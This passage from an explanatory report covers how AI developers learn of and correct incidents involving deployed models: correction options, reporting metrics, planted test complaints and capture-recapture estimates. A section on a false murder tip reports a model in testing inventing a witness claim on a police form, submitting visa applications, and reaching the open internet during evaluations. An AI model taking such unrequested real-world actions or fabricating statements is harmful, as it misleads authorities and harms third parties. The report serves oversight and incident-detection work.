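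### Corrections and where they work

O'Brien and colleagues also list the corrections that a developer can apply to a released model. This is an early statement, from September 2023, and they illustrate it with invented scenarios instead of evidence of what has worked. They assume that the developer, or another company upstream, controls access to the model. The corrections fall into five groups:

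- blocking certain users, or admitting only approved ones
- limiting how often people can use the model, or how many applications can run on it
- restricting a capability, for example by filtering outputs or limiting how far the model can act on its own
- restricting uses, for example by banning high-stakes applications or cutting off tools such as a web browser
- shutting the model down, from withdrawing one version to destroying it.

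Who can apply them depends on the route:

| Correction | Developer's own service | Cloud host | Integrator that buys from the developer | Isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block users | Developer | Host, for an account | Developer for a pseudonym or account; integrator for a person | Operator |
| Limit frequency | Developer | Host | Developer for the account; integrator for each user | Operator |
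| Restrict a capability | Developer | Host, or the developer through its own classifiers | Developer for the model; integrator for the product | Operator in the application; developer only in a new version |
| Restrict a use | Developer, if it can recognise the use | Customer, or the host if it can recognise the use | Integrator; developer through its contract | Operator |
| Withdraw a version | Developer | Host, at the developer's request | Developer | Operator |

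These are typical arrangements, with some exceptions. Anthropic can probably apply most corrections directly on Microsoft Foundry, and OpenAI says it can update its classifiers on the Pentagon's classified cloud.

In Carewell's case, the integrator could act fastest and had already switched off answers about doses. The developer could add a filter for all customers that blocks any answer recommending daily methotrexate for arthritis. The filter would also protect patients of integrators that have not yet read the warning, but it would not fix the underlying fault, the model's reliance on a leaflet about the wrong drug.

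Corrections can also cause harm, for example if an emergency service depends on the model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers and customers to agree on a fallback in advance, such as an earlier version, ordinary software or a human operator. They suggest that contracts include these plans and the developer's right to make corrections. Before switching to an earlier version, engineers should run the same tests on it, because it may share the fault.

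O'Brien and colleagues also suggest exempting approved safety-critical customers from some restrictions. This works when the danger comes from other users, but if the model itself malfunctions, the exempt customers or the people they serve may be most at risk, as a pharmacy's patients would be here.

### Why silence is ambiguous

If an integrator has never reported an incident, that is weak evidence that its product is safe. Users may not have noticed the errors, support staff may have filed their complaints as refund requests, a lawyer may have stopped the report, or the developer's reporting address may no longer work. Similar gaps occur in medicine, where doctors fail to report most adverse drug reactions.

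An integrator's silence is more informative when the developer would have expected several reports. Suppose comparable integrators send one report per million sessions. An integrator with 5 million sessions should have sent about five. If incidents occur at random, there is only a 0.7% chance that it had none to send, so the developer should call the integrator. An integrator with 500,000 sessions has a 61% chance of having nothing to send, so the developer can infer very little from its silence.

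A monthly message of "nothing to report" at least confirms that the address works and that someone is responsible for using it. The message is more informative if it includes the number of complaints the integrator checked, such as "no incidents among 1,200 complaints", because the count suggests that someone looked. Without it, the message could be an automatic email.

### Four measures

A developer can follow four figures over time. The examples in this table are invented:

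| Measure | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the event to the developer's knowledge | Median of 8 days | It leaves out incidents that the developer has not yet heard of |
| Share of integrators that have ever reported | 30 of 200, or 15% | Small integrators may have had no incidents, and one old report counts forever |
| Share of incidents first learned from outsiders | 20 of 55, or 36% | It falls if journalists and researchers stop looking |
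| Share of reports complete enough to act on | 45 of 60, or 75% | It rises if the developer turns incomplete reports away |

The developer should measure reporting time from the event itself and record each stage separately. In Carewell's case, the notice reached the developer about seven and a half days after the dangerous answer. Nearly seven of those days passed before the daughter complained, and Carewell then took less than 19 hours to report it. A shorter deadline in the contract would have saved very little time, but a more visible reporting button might have helped.

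Reporting delays for recent months look shorter than they are because the slower reports have not yet arrived. On 5 December, for example, every known incident from November has a delay of at most 35 days. If the developer waits 90 days before calculating each month's figure, it can compare months fairly, though a few reports will still arrive later.

A report is complete enough to act on if staff can identify the model version and either reproduce the fault or stop it without asking for more information. A first notice may be brief, so the developer should assess completeness again after a week. Otherwise, integrators might hold back early warnings to protect their completeness scores.

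### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page about an unsolved murder had a Philadelphia police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), Claude wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, among other things, but had not forbidden submitting forms.

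Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That date fits a White House statement that Anthropic discovered several incidents in late September, published in full in Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police.

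Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of the tip only from Anthropic, then found that it had been in the website's records all along, marked as spam. No detective had received it, so nobody had a reason to complain. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic was the developer, the operator and the user, and it held the logs, so no integrator or customer slowed it down. It still took more than two months to notice, because logs can be kept without being read. Anthropic may watch customers' traffic more closely than its own tests, so this delay doesn't show how quickly it detects incidents in products. But if a cloud host had deleted the record after 30 days, the record would have been gone by 17 August, six weeks before anyone found the tip.

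In another case, according to Curi and colleagues, Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a model in testing had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May. The department processed none of them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the cases the company had identified had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. Switching off internet access is one of the tool limits that O'Brien and colleagues list.

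Anthropic did well here on the third of the four measures, because it found the tip before any outsider did, but it did badly on the first.

Searching old records can uncover incidents that nobody reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes another such search at Anthropic, for models that had reached the open internet during security evaluations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. All four cases came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, a pattern that a single report would not have revealed. On Bedrock, AWS would have to run such a search, and it could search only the records it had kept.

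### Planting test incidents

A developer can test a reporting channel by sending invented complaints through it. The developer first agrees on the test with one trusted person at the integrator. Someone then submits a complaint as a user would, without the support staff knowing that it is invented.

If the developer plants 20 test incidents and reports of 12 arrive, the channel's detection rate is 60%. With only 20 tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so 14 arrivals in a second round of 20 would not be good evidence of improvement.

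The eight failures are more useful than the percentage because the developer can trace them. Perhaps five reports were labeled "refund" in a support queue and went no further, and three reached a sales representative at the developer who did not pass them on. Each company then has a different problem to fix. The tests also show how long reports take to arrive and which details are lost on the way.

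Testing a reporting channel with invented complaints does not measure how many users stay silent, because the tests begin after someone has decided to complain. The tests also overstate how well the channel works if the invented complaints are clearer than real ones. Some test complaints should be vague, arrive at night or describe the harm without mentioning AI. Once staff know about the tests, they may pay more attention, which is good for safety but makes later results harder to compare with the first ones.

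The trusted person should have a list of the tests, so that nobody calls a fictional patient or sends a false report to a regulator. The developer's staff can then close each case as a benign positive. Tests should never go to the police or a hospital without their agreement, for the same reason that the Philadelphia police objected to Claude's tip.

To test whether it hears about misuse, the developer could, with a cloud host's consent, open a test account and send a harmless phrase that the classifier has been set to treat as forbidden. Invented complaints do not test this, because misuse usually shows up as a classifier flag, not a complaint. If the host flags the account but the developer receives no notice, reporting between the two companies has failed. On an isolated network, the operator would have to run the tests and report the result.

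### Estimating what both lists missed

Capture-recapture is a method biologists use to count animals. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. The fewer marked fish in the second catch, the more fish the lake probably contains.

A developer can treat two independent lists of incidents as two catches. Suppose that over one year, reports from inside the supply chain reveal 40 incidents, outside sources such as journalists and researchers reveal 25, and 10 are on both lists. The estimate is:

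- Total incidents: 40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100
- Incidents seen: 40 + 25 − 10 = 55
- Incidents missed: 100 − 55 = 45

Internal reports also covered 10 (40%) of the 25 incidents that outsiders found. If they covered the same share of all incidents, the 40 incidents reported internally would be 40% of a total of 100. Even if every assumption holds, chance alone gives that estimate a 95% range of very roughly 60 to 130.

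The main assumption is independence, meaning that an incident on one list is no more and no less likely than any other to be on the other list. In practice, serious incidents are more likely to appear on both. Suppose the year really had 275 incidents:

| | Incidents | Internal reports | Outside sources | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 25 | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Minor | 250 | 25 | 10 | 1 |
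| Total | 275 | 40 | 25 | 10 |

The totals are the same as before, so the simple formula still gives 100, which is far too low. Applying the formula to each row separately gives the correct answer of 25 serious and 250 minor incidents. But the estimate for minor incidents depends on a single shared incident, and with two it would have been 125. Estimates for serious incidents are therefore usually more reliable, and they also matter more.

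The lists also overlap too much if an entry on one leads to an entry on the other. For example, a newspaper article may prompt an integrator to report an incident it had kept quiet about. The developer should leave such a report off the internal list, or it will underestimate how many incidents it misses.

The opposite error occurs when being on one list keeps an incident off the other. If integrators settle complaints on condition that the customer says nothing publicly, journalists will hear of few incidents that the integrators report. If this reduces the overlap from 10 to 5, the estimate doubles to 200, although the number of incidents has not changed.

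Capture-recapture cannot count incidents that have no chance of appearing on either list, such as a wrong answer that nobody recognises as wrong.

The two tests can be combined. Planted complaints suggest that the channel delivers 60% of the reports users submit, and the overlap suggests that 40% of real incidents reach the developer. If both figures are right, users report about two-thirds of incidents (0.4 ÷ 0.6), and the channel loses more incidents than a better reporting button could recover. Raising delivery to 90% would bring 60% of incidents to the developer. Both figures are uncertain, so this is only a rough guide to what to fix first.

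### Public databases and industry sharing

Public AI incident databases are an obvious source for the outside list, but their records are hard to match with a developer's own. Nearly 45% of the malicious-use cases that Allmendinger and colleagues studied named no provider or deployer. If such gaps kept the developer from matching two of the ten shared incidents, its estimate would rise from 100 to 125. Companies sometimes leave out names deliberately. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

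The 45% figure counts missing names, so it does not measure how many incidents came from integrators. A report that an integrator sends privately to a developer would not normally appear in these databases.

The main industry channel is the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. According to the NIST workshop slides, it shares information on threats to the models, dangerous capabilities (in cyberattacks, for example) and vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks. It is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. A jailbreak found in one integrator's product would fit these categories, but Carewell's dosing error probably would not, since nobody exploited a flaw. The slides give no figures for how much information members share or how much of that information originated with an integrator.

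The US government has started to demand reports directly. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said in its 9 October statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not make the penalties clear. It also does not mention integrators, and developers cannot disclose incidents they do not know about. The NIST slides warn against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. A brief first notice followed by a fuller report would largely avoid this problem.

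O'Brien and colleagues suggest another approach, modelled on the information sharing and analysis centres through which companies exchange intelligence about cyber threats. An AI version could record whether each incident was reported by a developer, a host, an integrator, a user or the press. Developers could then compare their share of reports from integrators with the industry's, which would make it easier to tell whether a product with few reported incidents is unusually safe or its incidents are going unreported.
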